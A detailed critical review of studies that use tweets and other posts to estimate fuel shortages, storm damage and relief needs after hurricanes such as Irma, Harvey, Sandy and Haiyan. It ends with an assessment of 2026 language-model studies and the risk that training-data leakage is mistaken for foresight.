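Even the comparison of fit is in doubt, because the paper gives the null deviance as 51,961.01 in the text but 5,961.01 in the tables. Khare and colleagues' manuscript has the same mismatch, so typesetting didn't cause it. With the smaller figure, the pseudo-R² for same-day tweets falls from 0.987 to 0.884, slightly below the 0.904 for the previous day's tweets.

The smaller figure also makes the result for the model without tweets impossible. That model's residual deviance of 8,758.68 would make it worse than a model with no inputs, but a fitted model can always at least match one by ignoring its inputs. Its table also repeats the full model's weight for the number of stations to the last decimal place. Fitting a new model would almost never give an identical weight, so someone may have copied the row by mistake. The size of the improvement from tweets is unknown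 until someone re-runs the analysis.

The number of data points is also wrong. Eight cities over the seven training days make 56 city-days, but the tables imply that the researchers fitted the model to 72. The whole ten-day period has only 80, so the 72 must include at least 16 of the 24 test city-days. The researchers may have tested the model properly, then refitted it to more data before publishing the weights. If not, they tested it mostly on data they had already used to fit it.

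The researchers selected the model version with the lowest errors on the three test days, so some information from the test data leaked into their choice.

The collection of tweets may also be incomplete. It contains 1,048,575 tweets, exactly the number of rows an Excel worksheet can hold below a header row. This suggests that a spreadsheet cut the file short, though the paper mentions no such problem. The hourly averages also suggest missing data. Multiplying each city's average by 188 hours gives a whole number of tweets, but ten days have 240 hours. If the 188 hours ran without a break from midnight on 6 September, they would end on the evening of 13 September, the first test day. However, the researchers plot tweet counts up to 15 September, so the missing hours may have another cause.

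### Repeating yesterday's figure

Khare and colleagues compare their tweet forecasts with one another but don't test the final forecast against persistence. GasBuddy's published figures are detailed enough to do so. These are the percentages of stations without fuel each afternoon:

| Area | 10 Sept | 12 Sept | 13 Sept | 14 Sept | 15 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville | 70 | 62 | 41 | 33 | 22 |
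| Miami | 63 | 50 | 43 | 35 | 26 |
| Tampa | 57 | 50 | 36 | 29 | 24 |
| West Palm Beach | 56 | 48 | 36 | 27 | 19 |
| Tallahassee | 50 | 47 | 38 | 30 | 27 |
| Naples | 47 | 41 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| Orlando | 46 | 44 | 36 | 29 | 23 |
| Jacksonville | 46 | 42 | 32 | 26 | 20 |

A persistence forecast for Miami on 13 September would have been 50 per cent. The actual figure was 43 per cent, so the error is 7/43, or 16 per cent. Averaging these errors over all eight areas and three days gives a score that can be compared with the model's.

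| Forecast for 13 to 15 September | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues' model | 0.31 |
| Persistence, afternoon figures | 0.28 |
| Persistence, morning figures | 0.24 |
| Same percentage change as the day before, afternoon figures | 0.12 |

The comparison is approximate because the researchers' outage data differ in places from GasBuddy's page. The rule in the last row was also chosen with hindsight, and it is easy to find a rule that fits a steady decline once the decline is known. But by 12 September the share of stations without fuel was already falling in most areas, and a planner could have tried that rule without reading any tweets.

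The test days also came too late to show whether posts can warn of a shortage. Irma had passed, and fuel was arriving again. Port Everglades reopened on 12 September and Jacksonville on 13 September, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricane Irma & Hurricane Harvey Event Summary (Report #32)* (2017). On 14 September, 23 per cent of Florida's electricity customers still had no power, so some stations may have had fuel they couldn't pump.

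A warning would have been far more useful a week earlier. In Gainesville, the share of empty stations rose from 30 to 60 per cent between the mornings of 7 and 8 September. A forecast that assumed no change from the previous day would have missed half of the outages on 8 September. Tweets from 7 September would have been worth collecting if they could have predicted the jump, but the researchers used those days to train their model and so did not test it on them.

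Even a good forecast for the eight cities would have missed some stations that evacuees depended on. The Florida Department of Transportation describes continual shortages around Wildwood, where two main evacuation routes merge, and near Lake City further north. Neither was among the eight cities, and small towns with few stations probably produce few tweets.

### Why fuel is a favourable case

Fuel shortages are probably about the easiest kind to detect from posts. Fuel is a single product that most Americans call "gas", and drivers can see a closed pump or a long queue from the road. Each station either has fuel or doesn't, and thousands of people were already reporting which stations had it.

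Bottled water has few of these advantages. Supermarkets, corner shops and relief centres all supply it, and a household with a full bath or a working tap may not need any. Medicines are harder still, because a well-stocked pharmacy can lack the one drug a patient needs, and few people will post about it.

Counts of stations without petrol miss some serious fuel needs. In *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, people in ten Puerto Rican communities described diesel shortages that began a couple of weeks after the storm. Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies needed diesel for their generators, and a map of stations without petrol wouldn't have shown which clinics were about to close.

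Talking about a fuel shortage can also help cause one. After Harvey, rumours set off a run on filling stations in Dallas, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Sprawl City Bank Run*. Tweets might predict that kind of shortage well, but publishing the forecast could send even more drivers to the pumps.

### Later work on fuel and other goods

The same team then predicted shortages at individual stations in *Using Social Media to Enhance the Search for Gasoline*. The models plan a driver's search to either give the best chance of finding fuel or take the least time. The researchers report an error of 12 per cent in predicting station shortages in four Florida cities during Irma. This isn't comparable with the earlier 31 per cent, which was the error for city totals.

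Differences in supply contracts also make it difficult to predict outages at single stations from nearby tweets. According to the Florida Department of Transportation, stations with contracts had priority during Irma, while those that bought surplus fuel on the open market might get none. One station could therefore run out while another on the same street still had fuel, and drivers' tweets are unlikely to mention which stations had contracts.

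Islam and colleagues modelled the shortage without any posts. They treated it as an epidemic, since drivers who find one station empty go to the next and may empty that as well. S is the share of stations that have fuel but could run out, I is the share that are empty, and R is the share that have been refilled:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

β sets how fast stations run out and γ how fast suppliers refill them. The researchers estimated both from GasBuddy's figures, so their model inherits the gaps in that record. They then calculated what earlier deliveries might have achieved. Around Naples and Fort Myers, an intensive half-day of refuelling before landfall would have cut the peak from 55 to 37 per cent of stations.

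The model is more relevant to a supplier's decisions than a count of tweets because it links an action to a result. But it assumes that a refilled station doesn't run out again, and the rebound in West Palm Beach on 8 and 9 September casts doubt on this. Islam and colleagues also fitted the model to the whole course of the shortage, whereas a planner would have had to estimate β and γ from the first day or two.

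Other researchers measure demand from visits to filling stations. In Houston, visits rose by 51 per cent shortly before Harvey made landfall, according to *Quantifying Community Resilience Based on Fluctuations in Visits to Point-of-Interest* (2020). *Analyzing Gas Station Visits during Hurricane Ida* found that visits tended to surge in the two days before landfall, and that the surge lasted longer in the places people evacuated to. Visit data show where people are buying fuel even if nobody complains, but a station that runs dry will lose visitors while demand is still high.

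Research on evacuation traffic has used data from multiple storms more than research on fuel shortages has. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (2026) uses hourly readings from road detectors over ten days for each hurricane, and *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) also covers more than one storm. Fuel researchers could also train a model on Irma and test it on Florence, since GasBuddy published outage figures for both.

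Khare and colleagues believe their method could predict shortages of other goods, but they tested it only on fuel. They cite an earlier study by Gu and colleagues (2014) that covers food, water and petrol. It uses people's reports of conditions at particular sites and fills gaps using nearby sites and earlier reports. To describe what people ate and drank, Turner-McGrievy, Karami and colleagues (2020) counted mentions of 173 foods and drinks in more than 500,000 tweets about four hurricanes that affected South Carolina. To turn such counts into a shortage forecast, researchers would need a record of which shops had run out, as GasBuddy provided for fuel.

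## Posts compared with official damage and aid records

Few other goods have a record like GasBuddy's running count of gas stations without fuel, so researchers have mostly checked posts about water, food or shelter against records that insurers and governments compile after a storm. Most of those records measure damage.

### Storm tweets and damage per person after Sandy

The best-known of these studies, *Rapid Assessment of Disaster Damage Using Social Media Activity* by Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues (2016), covers Hurricane Sandy. The researchers collected tweets containing words such as "hurricane", "Sandy" and "flooding". According to Motherboard, the tweets date from 15 October to 12 November 2012, two weeks either side of landfall.

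The researchers first compared 50 American metropolitan areas and found that people tweeted more about the storm the closer they were to its path. They then compared the tweets with damage figures from insurance claims and FEMA data. They found that places with more storm tweets per person had also suffered more damage per person, and they call the correlation strong.

Dividing both quantities by population prevents them from correlating just because big cities have more of each, but sharing a divisor can also create a correlation, as an example with three invented towns shows.

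| Residents | Storm tweets | Damage | Tweets per 1,000 residents | Damage per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $10m | 100 | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 | $10m | 20 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $10m | 10 | $1,000 |

Every town has the same number of tweets and the same damage, yet the last two columns correlate perfectly. Seaside resorts could produce this pattern in real data because they have few permanent residents but many holiday homes and visitors. The Sandy result could still be real. A researcher could check by predicting total damage from population alone, then seeing whether adding tweets improves the prediction.

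Motherboard also reported that tweets predicted damage slightly more accurately than FEMA's own model. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues compared tweets with the insurance and aid records and, separately, with the model's estimates. Those comparisons can't show whether tweets or the model better predicts the claims, because that would require comparing the model with the claims too, in the same places. Even if tweets correlated more strongly with the claims, FEMA's model would still have the advantage of estimating damage in dollars.

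The finding seems to extend beyond Sandy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Twitter May Be Faster Than FEMA Models for Tracking Disaster Damage* reports that the team repeated the analysis for 12 other disasters, and it worked for 11 of them. The exception was a flood in a thinly populated part of Alaska, where presumably few people were tweeting.

The main advantage of tweets is that they are available immediately, whereas insurers take months to settle claims. But much of the two-week period after landfall is too late for emergency supplies, and a tweet about a flooded basement describes damage that has already happened, so the method estimates current damage.

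### A strong correlation that disappears inside a city

Someone allocating trucks within Houston needs to know which neighbourhoods are worst off. In a master's thesis at Columbia University, Zhou (2019) found no significant spatial relationship between tweets and Harvey's damage across the city, using three measures the thesis calls tweet awareness, tweet activity and tweet focus.

This result and the one for Sandy could both be correct. In the invented example below, three neighbourhoods are in a coastal city that the storm hit and three are in a city far inland.

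| Neighbourhood | Storm posts per 1,000 people | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal A | 20 | $1,000 |
| Coastal B | 22 | $1,150 |
| Coastal C | 24 | $1,000 |
| Inland A | 2 | $100 |
| Inland B | 4 | $250 |
| Inland C | 6 | $100 |

The correlation is 0.97 across all six neighbourhoods but exactly zero within each city. The posts show that the coastal city is in trouble, which is already known from the news, but they don't help in choosing between its neighbourhoods.

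A null result in one thesis is weak evidence of no relationship, since a real one could go undetected if too few tweets had usable locations. Still, anyone quoting a correlation between posts and damage should say how large the areas were and how far apart they were.

### The Harvey damage that FEMA's estimates left out

Researchers at Rice University's Kinder Institute for Urban Research tracked more than a million tweets between 25 August and 8 September 2017, and compared reports of damage with FEMA's initial estimates for Hurricane Harvey. FEMA's estimates left out 46 per cent of the damage reports from Twitter, according to Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018). The researchers also used records from CrowdSource Rescue, a volunteer platform that was set up during the storm and gathered 5,200 requests for rescue.

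In the later journal version, *Lessons from Harvey*, Villegas and Martinez (2021) put the missing share at 36 to 53 per cent. To identify damage, they extracted addresses from calls for help in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and treated each as a sign of damage to that parcel of land. They argue that officials could have this information within hours of a tweet, while FEMA's initial estimates often arrive weeks later.

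The study measured the share of tweeted addresses that FEMA's estimates left out. People often summarise the finding as FEMA missing half the damage, which is a broader claim. The share of FEMA's damaged buildings that nobody tweeted about requires a different calculation, and it could be enormous. Suppose people tweeted 1,000 addresses and FEMA listed 100,000 damaged buildings. If 46 per cent of the tweeted addresses were missing from FEMA's list, the two sources would have 540 buildings in common. The tweets would include 460 addresses that FEMA had not listed, but 99,460 of the buildings on FEMA's list would not appear in the tweets.

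Posts are therefore better used to supplement FEMA's estimates than to replace them, and the researchers present them that way. A few hundred extra addresses could matter a lot if they cluster in a neighbourhood that officials had assumed had not flooded.

### When the official figure is itself an estimate

FEMA's initial damage figures for Harvey came from models, not from inspections of each house. If a tweet reports damage at an address where the model showed no flooding, either the tweet or the model could be wrong.

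The model may have missed a real flood. Harvey's rain flooded streets far from any river, and a model that calculates how far rivers overflow will leave those streets out. Aerial photos can also miss or understate flooding, because pilots usually have to wait for the sky to clear, and by then the water has drained from some streets and fallen below its peak in others.

A tweet asking for rescue may be a poor sign of damage. A family in a dry second-floor flat might call for rescue because the road is under water and a child needs insulin, but FEMA would have no damage to the flat to record. People also post on behalf of relatives and sometimes get the address wrong, and software can match a correct address to the wrong parcel.

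A method from ecology suggests how much damage the two sources together might imply. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If 54 per cent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 54 per cent of all the fish. In the same way, if FEMA's list included 54 per cent of the damaged addresses that people tweeted, it might include about 54 per cent of all damaged buildings:

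true number ÷ FEMA's number = 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85

The range in the journal version is 1.6 to 2.1 times FEMA's figure. This agrees well with what the city of Houston found by other means. According to the Houston Housing and Community Development Department's *Harvey Data Project*, the department hired data analysts and engineers to re-estimate the damage, and they concluded that homes had suffered almost twice as much as traditional methods had indicated.

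The agreement may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that every tweeted address was damaged and that a building's chance of being on FEMA's list had nothing to do with its chance of being in a tweet. If people tweeted most from the kind of street the model handles badly, 1.85 is too high. The city's figure also covers a different area and measures the amount of damage, not the number of buildings. Still, the city's work makes it harder to dismiss the missing addresses as Twitter users' errors.

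The same problem affects any model that learns from official damage figures. *Rapid Disaster Damage Estimation Based On Geo-referenced Social Media Data* (2022) describes a neural network that estimates damage from a winter storm in Texas. The researchers had posts and FEMA survey figures for 338 ZIP codes, and they report an average accuracy of 68 per cent, which apparently means that estimates were off by about a third. They suggest using the network in rural parts of west Texas that had posts but no FEMA survey. Such a model would be most useful there, but nobody can check its estimates without survey figures. These places may also differ from the surveyed ones in ways that make the error larger.

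### Rescue calls, service calls and power cuts

Calls for help indicate need more directly than damage figures do. During Harvey, people who needed rescue could call 911, call the Coast Guard or post online. Cadets at the Coast Guard Academy worked with volunteers to collect the online requests. *A Geospatial Comparison of 911 Calls, Social Media Posts, and Coast Guard* maps where each type of request was concentrated and reports "striking differences" between the three.

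The maps from the three sources differ, even though all three record people asking for rescue from the same flood. A model trained on posts could therefore score badly against 911 calls and well against Coast Guard calls, or the reverse, while being equally good at identifying people in danger. The differences may also be useful, because people who can't get through to 911 may turn to the other two.

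*Leveraging Machine Learning and Twitter Data to Identify High Hazard*, another Harvey study, used online rescue requests to map likely flooding in Harris County from 25 to 31 August. Its model was built with MaxEnt, a program that ecologists use to map where a species is likely to live from a list of sightings. The study used the locations of rescue requests in place of sightings. MaxEnt identified the physical and social characteristics those locations shared, then marked similar places as likely to have flooded.

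The researchers tested the map on the 15 per cent of rescue requests they had held back and on calls about flooding to Houston's 311 line. The map showed a much larger flood than either satellite images or FEMA's estimates of river flooding. The 311 calls are the better check because the model wasn't trained on any 311 calls. But a map that marks a larger area as flooded will contain more calls even if it also marks many dry places. To show that the extra area is right, researchers also need to know how many of the marked places stayed dry, which neither rescue requests nor 311 calls reliably record.

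The evidence is clearer for power cuts. *An Analysis of Disturbances in Critical Energy Infrastructure Through Social Media* points out that damaged equipment can be hard to find and that the weather may stop crews from searching for it, so reports from residents could help. In a collection of more than 10 million tweets, hourly counts of those containing "power", "outage", "electri" or "utility" had a moderate to strong correlation with outage reports from the same hours. Comparing changes over time is closer to what a forecaster needs than comparing places. However, both series rise when a storm arrives and fall when it leaves. If tweets give earlier notice, one hour's tweets should predict the next hour's outages better than the current outages do.

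Counts of keywords such as "power" also mix complaints about outages with remarks about the strength of the wind. In *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction*, Mihunov, Jafari and colleagues (2022) tried to separate out the useful posts about Harvey by grouping tweets into topics and extracting those that describe damaged infrastructure.

The most informative comparison may be between need posts and 211 calls for the same ZIP codes and days, because both record requests for particular goods. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although several 211 services already publish their counts.

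### Relief supplies by province after Typhoon Haiyan

Two studies tried to estimate demand for supplies directly. In *A topic model based framework for identifying the distribution of demand*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied Typhoon Haiyan, which killed about 6,300 people in the Philippines in November 2013. They found 21 hashtags connected with the storm and collected 44,063 tweets from the week they studied.

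To find the tweets about supplies, they used a topic model, which finds groups of related words without labelled examples. A single tweet has too few words to show much of a pattern, so their version pools every pair of words that appears in the same tweet anywhere in the collection. It assumes that each pair comes from one hidden topic:

P(wᵢ, wⱼ) = Σ θ_z × φ_z(wᵢ) × φ_z(wⱼ), summed over all topics z

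Here θ_z is the share of all pairs that belong to topic z, and φ_z(w) is the probability of word w within that topic. If "water" and "food" often appear together, the model fits the data better when it gives both words a high probability in the same topic. The researchers chose 12 topics and classed four of them as demand.

They then built a dictionary of supply words, starting with frequent words that also appear in a Chinese national standard for emergency goods. To these they added words that often appear alongside them, synonyms and Filipino terms. They used software to search the tweets for names of provinces, cities and villages, and counted the supply words linked to each province. When they checked 1,906 of the tweets with place names, the software had identified the right place in 83 per cent.

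Some of the dictionary's entries are wrong. The Filipino entry for "power" is *kapangyarihan*, which means power in the sense of authority. People complaining about a power outage use *kuryente* (electricity). The dictionary also lists *tela*, which means cloth, under food.

The definition of demand is a bigger problem. One of the four demand topics covers Red Cross appeals and donations by text message, and another covers volunteers packing relief goods. Zhang and colleagues deliberately count tweets about aid deliveries as demand, reasoning that agencies send supplies where people need them. A planner who followed the resulting map would tend to send more aid to places that were already getting it.

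The researchers compared the topics with hand labels on 500 tweets, 100 from each of five categories. For demand, they report a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.6, although that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.69. They also compared the map with the Philippine government's final report on the typhoon and concluded that the two were consistent, because Leyte and Cebu had the most supply words, the worst damage to homes and the highest rebuilding costs.

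The ranking of those two provinces does match. The quantities match much less well.

| | Leyte | Cebu | Cebu's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply words in tweets | 146 | 80 | 35% |
| Damaged houses | 201,464 | 62,594 | 24% |
| Rebuilding needs (billion pesos) | 44 | 8 | 15% |

Dividing supplies between the two provinces by tweet count would have given Cebu a share more than twice as large as its share of the rebuilding costs. There is a similar discrepancy for medical supplies. Leyte, Samar and Eastern Samar had 90 per cent of the casualties, but Cebu had more medical words (19) than Samar (15). This is most likely because Cebu has a large city and an airport, and relief workers used it as a base. In one of the demand topics, "cebu" appears alongside "send", "arriv", "airport" and "ship".

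These counts are also tiny. The comparison for tents and shelter uses only 11 words for Leyte and four for Samar. The government report measures houses and pesos, so even a perfect match with it wouldn't show how much rice or medicine people lacked.

Zhang and colleagues also report that each province's population divided by its distance from the typhoon's path correlates with its tweet count at 0.53. This ratio would make a good baseline, and a planner could calculate it before landfall from the forecast track. The researchers don't test whether the tweets match the damage better than this ratio does.

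Tweets about demand also came late, with relatively few on the day of landfall and a significant rise from the third day. That may still be faster than a ground survey of remote islands, where a rough map in the first week could have some value. Zhang and colleagues accept that agencies distribute supplies to communities much smaller than a province, and suggest using a more detailed list of place names. But the tweets contained so few supply words even for whole provinces that most villages would have none.

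### Food needs in Florida after Irma

Chen and Ji (2021), in *Public Demand Estimation Following Disasters Through Integrating Social Media and Community Demographics*, tried to convert a count of people who post into a number of people in the whole population, a problem that most other studies ignore. Their example is demand for food in Florida between 10 and 15 September 2017.

1. They collected 14,791 geotagged tweets by 5,867 people.
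2. They guessed each person's race or ethnicity by looking up the surname in census data.
3. They marked anyone who used the word "food", "meal", "noodle", "rice" or "hungry" as needing food, which gave 222 people.
4. For each group and day, they estimated the share of people in need and a range of uncertainty.
5. They multiplied each share by the group's population and added up the results.

The fourth step uses Bayesian statistics. If n of the N people in a group mention food, the estimate of the true share follows this distribution:

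share in need ~ Beta(n + 0.5, N − n + 0.5)

On 14 September, for example, the figures for Black users were 3 out of 79, which gives an average of 4.4 per cent and a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 10 per cent. Reporting the range is a sensible way to show how uncertain an estimate from a few tweets is, and few other studies in this field attempt it.

But the range accounts only for sampling error. It is calculated as if everyone who wrote "food" lacked food and everyone else had enough. The averages for the four groups that day run from 3.0 to 4.6 per cent, so in a state of about 21 million people, the method implies that more than 600,000 needed food. Some of the tweets may have been about ordinary meals. Chen and Ji have no figures from before the storm, so they can't subtract the people who mention food in any ordinary week. Among white users, the share rose from 1.7 per cent on the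 day of landfall to 3.0 per cent on 14 and 15 September, which might reflect growing hunger or restaurants reopening.

The surname method can also introduce the kind of bias it is meant to remove. In the census data, 71 per cent of people called Smith are white and 23 per cent are Black. The method assigns every Smith to the largest group, so it counts Black Smiths as white. Chen and Ji observe that Black people make up a smaller share of their sample of Twitter users than of Florida's population, but at least part of that gap could come from the method.

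The counts are inconsistent too. Chen and Ji say they could assign a race or ethnicity to 1,668 users in total, but their daily figures for the four groups add up to 1,840 on 10 September alone. The figures for 15 September add up to exactly 1,668, so they may have reported the last day's count as the total. They also place the peak in food demand on 13 September in one passage and on 14 September in another.

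Chen and Ji didn't compare the estimate with any outside record. They observe that demand rises after the storm and then falls, as one would expect, and they show that the range narrows when they multiply all the counts by the same factor. The narrowing follows from the formula and would happen even if every tweet were unrelated to hurricane needs. They acknowledge that the method needs systematic validation before agencies use it to allocate relief.

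### Why a match between places is weaker than a forecast

Posts and damage can correlate because both depend on the storm. *Using Twitter Data to Determine Hurricane Category* (Yue, Kondari and colleagues, 2023) found that tweets from an area during Harvey and Irma correlated with the hurricane's strength there, and it proposes a way to predict a hurricane's category from tweets. Meteorologists already measure hurricane strength with aircraft and satellites, so the result is more useful as a warning that tweet counts may be little more than an indirect measurement of the wind.

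Statisticians can estimate what remains of a correlation after allowing for a shared cause. If P is posts, D is damage, W is wind and r is the correlation between two of them, the partial correlation is:

(r_PD − r_PW × r_DW) ÷ √((1 − r_PW²) × (1 − r_DW²))

Suppose wind has a correlation of 0.80 with posts and 0.75 with damage. Wind alone would then produce a correlation of 0.60 (0.80 × 0.75) between posts and damage. If researchers observed a correlation of 0.70, which most would call strong, the partial correlation after controlling for wind would be only 0.25. Posts would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in damage that wind left unexplained. Population can also produce a correlation between posts and damage when researchers compare raw counts, as Zhang and colleagues did.

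A study that compares all the posts about a storm with the storm's total damage also can't show which came first, so it can't show whether the posts would have given planners any lead time.

Damage can also be a poor measure of need. A street of wrecked houses may need no drinking water for a week because everyone has left. People on the upper floors of an undamaged tower block 20 miles away may have no water because a power cut has stopped the pumps. The 211 calls from Texas after Katrina showed a similar mismatch between damage and need.

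FEMA's aid applications for Harvey and Irma have been public for years, and they would allow a more direct test than any of these studies made. A researcher could use the posts available on the night a storm made landfall to predict how many households in each ZIP code would report needing food over the following week, then check whether that prediction was more accurate than one based on the forecast wind and the population.

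## Language models checked against storm reports and flood data

A language model can process thousands of posts and describe in one step what a storm did. Earlier researchers used separate classifiers, word lists and regressions for this. Two studies from 2026 checked such descriptions against official records. Jeong and colleagues used the National Hurricane Center's storm reports on Irma and Harvey, and Xiao and colleagues used estimates of Harvey's flooding and damage around Houston. Both teams reconstructed what a storm had already done, and neither predicted the need for supplies. But anyone who wants to forecast needs from posts with a language model also has to know whether its output depends on the posts.

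### Cause and effect in 20,000 posts

Jeong and colleagues asked models to extract cause-and-effect links, such as storm surge leading to flooding, from 9,824 posts about Irma and 10,662 about Harvey. To score the answers, they built a reference graph for each storm, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

1. They started with a general framework for storm risk, called an impact chain. It lists hazards, the people and property exposed to them, vulnerabilities and impacts, and links them together.
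2. They looked in official reports on the storm for passages that supported each link.
3. They deleted every link that had no explicit support, and two specialists in disaster response reviewed the result.

Each model received the name of the storm, the framework's list of variables and 20 posts at a time. It returned pairs of causes and effects, and the researchers merged the pairs from all the batches. Supplying the variables makes scoring simpler, because nobody has to decide whether "flooded streets" and "inundation" are the same thing, but it also gives the models part of the answer.

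| Average F1 | Irma | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B, a small open model | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.3, given the same posts | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.3, also able to search social media | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Grok's lead over GPT-5.5 came mostly from its search, which may have returned posts written long after the storms, including some that quote the official reports.

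The F1 score here counts variables and links together:

F1 = 2 × (correct variables + correct links) ÷ (all variables and links in both graphs)

The published scores imply that the Irma graph has eight variables and 12 links. A model that picked the right eight variables but joined them with four wrong links would therefore still score 2 × 8 ÷ (8 + 8 + 12 + 4), or 0.50. On links alone, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.45 for Irma, which gives an F1 of about 0.53. Its F1 on links for Harvey was about 0.47.

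Random links are also a weak baseline, and the general framework would have been a stronger one. The researchers created the reference graph by deleting links from this framework and adding none, so the framework contains every link in the reference graph and its recall is 1. They don't report how many links they deleted, but if it was half, the framework would score 0.67 on links alone without using any posts, compared with about 0.60 for the best model.

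### What GPT-5.5 found in uninformative posts

As a control, Jeong and colleagues then turned off search and gave the models only posts that CrisisMMD marks as uninformative, 677 for Irma and 799 for Harvey. Few other teams in this field have tried this kind of control.

| Average F1 | Irma, main test | Irma, uninformative posts | Harvey, main test | Harvey, uninformative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
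| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Refused |

With nothing useful to read, GPT-5.5 kept 82 per cent of its score for Irma and 62 per cent for Harvey.

From the uninformative Irma posts, GPT-5.5 produced an average of between three and four links per run, all of them correct. From the 9,824 posts in the main test, it produced about five correct links and three wrong ones. The researchers also counted how many links had to be added, deleted or reversed to turn each graph into the reference. GPT-5.5's Irma graph needed 8.6 corrections after the uninformative posts and 9.6 in the main test, so by this measure the extra posts made it slightly worse. For Harvey, the extra posts helped, reducing the corrections from 11.2 to 9.2. Mistral-7B's Irma graph needed 17.2 corrections in the main test, more than the 12 needed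 to build the reference starting with no links.

The control may understate how many links GPT-5.5 could add without evidence. Each batch gives the model another chance to add a link, and the uninformative Irma posts filled about 34 batches, compared with about 490 in the main test.

It's less clear whether GPT-5.5 was using general knowledge or memory of what happened in Irma. A forecaster is entitled to use general knowledge, such as the fact that storm surge causes flooding. GPT-5.5's training data end on 1 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, and Grok 4.3's end in December 2025, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3*. Both dates fall years after the official reports came out, so the training data may well include the documents that supplied the answers. The researchers could separate the two kinds of knowledge by repeating the control with an invented storm name. If the score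 fell, the drop would probably be due to memory.

### How memory can pass for foresight

Suppose a researcher gives a model posts from 25 August 2017 and asks which parts of Houston will need boats on 28 August. The model was probably trained on years of articles about where Harvey flooded, so it can name the right neighbourhoods, cite a few of the posts as its reasons, and appear to be forecasting. This problem, called leakage through training data, remains even if the researcher withholds later posts, because the articles can't be removed from a finished model.

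Telling a model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date only partly stops it from using that knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with several hundred forecasting questions about public events. The answers were graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in scores between questions whose answers the models could have read and questions whose answers they couldn't. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33 per cent, and the researchers suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the instruction may also work poorly for Harvey, which was very heavily reported.

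A comparison of two models on the same questions suggests that the earlier questions weren't simply easier. For events in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have read the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have read about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, even though they had larger gaps than the others.

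A model doesn't have to remember the whole answer to benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × true outcome

Here w is the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. Blending in the memory removes a share w × (2 − w) of the squared error. If the estimate without the memory is that 20 per cent of a ZIP code flooded, and the truth is 60 per cent, a memory of strength 0.5 moves the estimate to 40 per cent. The error halves, from 40 points to 20, but the squared error falls by three-quarters, from 1,600 to 400. Even a memory of strength 0.3 removes 51 per cent of the squared error.

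In this model, leakage helps most when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Harvey stalled for four days and dropped more than 60 inches of rain in some places, and people have written about it ever since. So it is close to the worst storm for testing a language model's foresight, even though it is one of the storms with the most data.

### Estimating Harvey's flooding by ZIP code

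CrisiSense-RAG, the system built by Xiao and colleagues, estimates the percentage of each ZIP code's area under water at the peak of the flood and the average percentage of damage per building. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a language model.

The collection contains 458,453 tweets, the 311 calls described earlier, rain-gauge readings, 3,507 aerial images and past FEMA losses. Fewer than 1 per cent of tweets carry a geotag, so the software looks for posts that mention local streets and landmarks. It ranks the text by similarity of meaning and separately by matching keywords, then scores each item by adding 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from the two lists. A tweet ranked third in both lists scores slightly higher than one ranked first in one and tenth in the other. Another model re-sorts the top 20. Of the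 4,140 tweets retrieved this way, 60 per cent named a street or neighbourhood, so many of the rest may have described somewhere else.

One language model then makes an estimate from the text and the rainfall, and a separate estimate from the images. The aircraft took those images on 31 August, three or four days after the peak, when much of the water had drained away, so averaging the two estimates would underestimate the flood. The rules for combining them therefore ignore an image that shows no water, and give the text about three-quarters of the weight when an image confirms flooding. For damage, images can raise the text estimate but not lower it.

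These rules make sense, but the researchers' best example doesn't follow them. In ZIP code 77040, the text estimate was 35 per cent and the image estimate was 60 per cent. The researchers report a combined figure of 45.1 per cent, which exactly matches the true value, but the highest result the published weights allow for these two estimates is 42.5 per cent. The code may differ from the written rules, or someone may have misreported one of the inputs.

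Xiao and colleagues tested the system on 110 ZIP codes with four language models. They took the true flood extent from FEMA's flood-depth map and the true damage from separate estimates for individual buildings, which cover 104 of the ZIP codes. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| | Flooding: all sources | Flooding: no images | Flooding: no tweets | Damage: all sources | Damage: no images | Damage: no tweets |
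|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 12.1 |

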